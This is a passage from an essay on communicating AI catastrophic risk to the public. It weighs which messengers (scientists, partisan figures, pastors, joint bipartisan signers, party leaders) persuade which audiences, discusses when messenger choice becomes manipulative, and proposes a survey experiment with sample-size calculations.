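No published study appears to have measured whether the letters, the encyclical or the resignations changed public opinion. The nearest evidence concerns a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, in which leading scientists and AI executives called extinction from AI a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it. Of those who disagreed and gave reasons, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while others thought different threats were more urgent. A better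 messenger might not overcome these objections, because they are to the claim itself.

### Differences from climate change

AI has no settled party divide. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, also start from the observation that AI has not become strongly polarizing. A divide may be forming now, since the gap between the parties on the pace of AI had reached 22 points by September 2026.

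With no clear party line on AI, a Republican's warning about it is less surprising than one about climate change, so it should persuade listeners less. But Republicans also risk less by warning about AI, so more of them might be willing to speak up.

Another difference is that the heads of AI companies warn about their own products. A warning that could hurt sales should count as speaking against their interest, but listeners may suspect that it is meant to advertise how powerful the product is or to invite rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is grave, and that an executive would be 60% likely to warn if it was and 40% likely if it wasn't. Hearing the warning should raise her estimate only to 60%. Someone who gives up a job and shares to issue the same warning has less to gain from exaggerating. But former employees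 can have grievances or new projects to promote, and no experiment has compared them with executives.

The public has little trust in AI executives. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that 13% of Americans trusted AI company chiefs "a lot" to make decisions about AI, while 34% didn't trust them at all. Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that, by 54% to 15%, voters want technology executives to stay out of politics. Both results concern executives' power more than their honesty, so a person could reasonably believe Altman's warning and still not want him to make the rules.

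Experts also disagree more about AI catastrophe than about climate change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, though this doesn't show that the arguments are right.

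### Scientists only

One strategy is to leave public warnings to scientists. The best support for this from climate research is the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, in which messages about the scientific consensus strengthened belief in warming most among both Democrats and Republicans. Scientists may also be harder to dismiss as partisan. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that Americans' views of AI scientists depend less on politics than their views of climate scientists do.

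AI scientists have no consensus to report comparable to the one among climate scientists. The most effective climate message also warned people about fake debates that make scientists seem divided. A campaign about AI can't honestly give that warning, because the debate is real. Many people don't trust AI scientists, either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists' credibility slips* found that 28% of Americans considered AI scientists trustworthy, compared with 54% for climate scientists and 59% for scientists in general. Only 15% thought AI scientists shared their values.

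Supporters of this strategy can reply that "AI scientist" probably makes people think of someone who builds AI for a company. When Washington AI Network asked whom people trusted to make decisions about AI, 54% trusted "independent scientists" at least somewhat, compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, university researchers and international bodies were the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety. A university researcher could also make the more modest claim that most experts think catastrophe deserves concern, though they disagree about how likely it is.

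This seems a sound basis for warnings to the general public, but one in five adults in the same poll trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. The share was 29% among conservatives and 30% among people very concerned about AI's long-term effects. A warning from another scientist may not help much with someone who is already worried and thinks all the experts are compromised.

### Speakers matched to each audience

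Campaigns could instead send pastors to evangelicals, retired officers to conservatives and labor leaders to union members. The New Climate Voices trial is the strongest climate evidence for this approach, because its ads with conservative speakers raised worry about climate change by 13 points among Republicans who saw them in ordinary life. But the trial didn't test the same ads with other speakers. In the military experiments, a scientist did about as well with conservatives as a soldier did.

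Speakers who share an audience's background also disagree with one another. Robert Maginnis, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who works for the evangelical Family Research Council, argued in The Washington Stand that Humans First's proposal would give the federal government too much power over information. He cited the Internal Revenue Service's scrutiny of 292 conservative groups and quoted Isaiah. An evangelical veteran could find him at least as convincing as Bannon. Conservative Catholics had a similar choice in 2015, when Catholic politicians gave them reasons to discount Pope Francis on climate.

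Maginnis called the fear of catastrophic misuse a genuine national security concern and objected only to the remedy. A matched speaker may therefore do better by explaining the danger than by endorsing a particular law. Zhou's experiment also suggests this, since Republicans in it reacted badly to a Republican who called for government action on climate.

Campaigns that match speakers to audiences should be careful about matching the arguments too. A conservative might warn that liberal technologists are building AI to replace religion and the family, while a progressive might warn that billionaires are building it to crush workers. Each argument could appeal to its intended audience, but the other side will hear it too. Liberals who see AI safety presented as a fight against liberals may decide it isn't for them. To avoid this, different speakers could make the same central claim about the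 danger and each explain why it matters to them.

Social media makes it easier to reach narrow audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups have turned to online creators after spending a decade trying to persuade elite institutions. Andrea Miotti, who runs the advocacy group ControlAI, said creators are "a big way that the public consumes information." Creators can reach people who never read an open letter, but their reach doesn't show whether viewers believe them.

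### Joint statements from both parties

A joint statement lets supporters of both parties hear from their own side at the same time. When Australians learned that both main party leaders favored emissions trading, the gap between the leaders' supporters shrank from about 40 points to 22. Trump's vaccine endorsement caused polarization when he made it alone, but not when he made it jointly with Fauci.

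But total support in Australia hardly changed, because support for the plan fell among Labor supporters as it rose among Coalition supporters. A joint statement could even reduce support on both sides. Suppose Bannon's name raises support for a rule by 4 points among Republicans and lowers it by 6 among Democrats, while Rice's name raises it by 4 among Democrats and lowers it by 6 among Republicans. If the effects add up, support falls by 2 points in both parties.

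This objection matters less for AI than it did for climate. Large majorities of both parties already favor mandatory safety standards, so a joint statement could succeed simply by preventing a partisan split. It could do that only if people heard about it and recognized signers from their own side. Bannon and Rice are well-known partisans, but neither can speak for a party. A Republican might also see the October 2025 statement as the work of the scientists and the advocacy group behind it. A shorter list of signers, half from each party, would make the agreement between the parties easier to notice.

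Joint statements also tend to be vague, because the signers have to agree on every word. The October 2025 statement was fairly specific about what to stop, but it didn't say who would enforce a ban or how. Such a statement may be enough to show that concern about the danger isn't partisan, but voters can't tell from it which bill to support.

### Party leaders who can pass laws

A governor can sign a law, and a Senate majority leader can bring a bill to a vote. They also probably have more influence on their own supporters than most other speakers. Republican support for a carbon policy was 19 points higher when participants learned that Republicans, rather than Democrats, had proposed it, and Tesler's experiment suggested that the public would be less skeptical about climate change if more Republicans in Congress believed in it.

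Leaders can also alienate voters on the other side, though, as Democrats did with strong Republicans on climate change and as Senator Sanders might by supporting a ban on superintelligence. President Trump, the leader Republicans are most likely to follow, opposes stricter AI rules.

But some important Republicans already differ with him. The Daily Herald lists Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among those worried about AI's rapid growth, mainly because of jobs, chatbots that harm teenagers, and electricity bills. Hardly any of this is about catastrophe, but a governor who has criticized AI companies over teenagers' safety could later raise larger dangers without seeming to switch sides.

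Republicans may also lose less support by breaking with their party on AI than on climate. In a second part of their survey, Toscano and Stone randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, then asked people whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who wanted the federal government to block state AI laws lost support, even among Republican-aligned voters. A Republican in those states might therefore gain votes by breaking with Trump on this question, whereas Bob Inglis lost his primary after breaking with his party on climate. But people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and the hypothetical candidates weren't under attack from Trump.

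It makes sense to involve leaders of both parties before either one makes AI catastrophe its own issue. If one party moves first, its leaders can still invite a sponsor from the other. But waiting for perfect balance delays legislation, because a member of Congress has to introduce a bill before Congress can pass it.

### Whether choosing a messenger is manipulative

A campaign can't avoid choosing who gives its warning. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly consider framing a natural and unavoidable part of communication. Choosing a speaker the audience trusts can also help people reason well. A churchgoer who can't judge the technical arguments may sensibly listen to a pastor who has studied them and has no reason to mislead her.

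Choosing a messenger becomes manipulative when the campaign leads listeners to believe something false. A pastor might not hold the view himself, or might pretend to know more than he does. An advocacy group might pay for his trip and write his remarks without telling the congregation. One practical test is whether the message would still persuade people who knew who chose the speaker, why, and who paid.

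Representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the 2025 evangelical letter with journalists, according to Perrigo. There is nothing wrong with an advocacy group helping people publicize a view they sincerely hold, but readers who take the letter as independent evidence that evangelicals are worried should know about the group's involvement. Online creators who work with AI safety groups should disclose that relationship for the same reason.

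Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize people over jobs and children partly because this would create demand for rules against AI's larger risks. Engagious likewise planned to begin with current problems, then use the credibility this earned to warn of catastrophe. If campaigners care mostly about extinction but talk only about jobs, voters may support a law for reasons its sponsors don't share, and may feel cheated if it does little for jobs.

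Campaigners can reply that the harms to workers and children are real, and that politicians routinely build coalitions of people with different motives. That is fair if they also say openly that catastrophe is their main concern. Doing so may not draw much attention away from the other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that warnings about extinction did not make people less concerned about AI's present harms. According to DIZH, a Swiss digital research initiative, the study consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain.

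### An experiment crossing speaker with message

Researchers who want to compare speakers usually have to invent quotations or attribute one person's words to another, as Benegal and Scruggs did with Chris Christie's. Hinton, Bannon and Rice all signed the October 2025 statement, so researchers could truthfully attribute the same text to any of them.

One version of the experiment would have 11 groups. A control group would read about something unrelated. The other ten would read the statement, credited to one of these:

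- no named person
- Hinton
- Bannon
- Rice
- Bannon and Rice together

For each of these, half the participants would also read a short factual account of the incident that Engagious used. This would separate the effects of the two changes that Engagious made at once. If Hinton did as well as Bannon among Republicans, a campaign would have less reason to look for conservative speakers. If the account helped no matter who had signed the statement, campaigns should spend more effort documenting incidents than recruiting celebrities.

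Researchers need a large enough sample of the people whose reactions they want to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, they need about 390 people in each. For 0.1 standard deviations, they need about 1,570. If they are studying how Republicans react, they need that many Republicans in each group.

| Smallest difference to detect | Republicans per group | Republicans in 11 groups |
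|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 390 | 4,290 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 17,270 |

Studying Democrats with the same precision would double the total sample sizes. Bolsen and colleagues had about 57 Republicans per group in their test of military speakers, so they could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

With 390 Republicans per group, researchers could combine the versions with and without the incident to get 780 for each speaker, enough to detect an average difference between speakers of about 0.14 standard deviations. Testing whether a speaker's advantage depends on the account of the incident is harder. Researchers would have to compare two differences, and the gap between them would need to be about 0.28 standard deviations for them to detect it.

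Researchers should choose one main outcome in advance to limit chance findings. The priority voters give AI may matter more than their belief in catastrophe, because most voters in Jain's poll who expect extinction don't rank AI among their top issues. Researchers should also ask about support for a specific safety rule, and about trust in the speaker, since a warning can damage the speaker's credibility without changing anyone's view of the danger.

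Participants should answer the same questions again two weeks later, without rereading the statement. Before showing the statement, the researchers should also ask whether participants recognize each name. A Republican who has never heard of Susan Rice can't react to her politics, and a description such as "Obama's national security adviser" would make her name a much stronger party cue.
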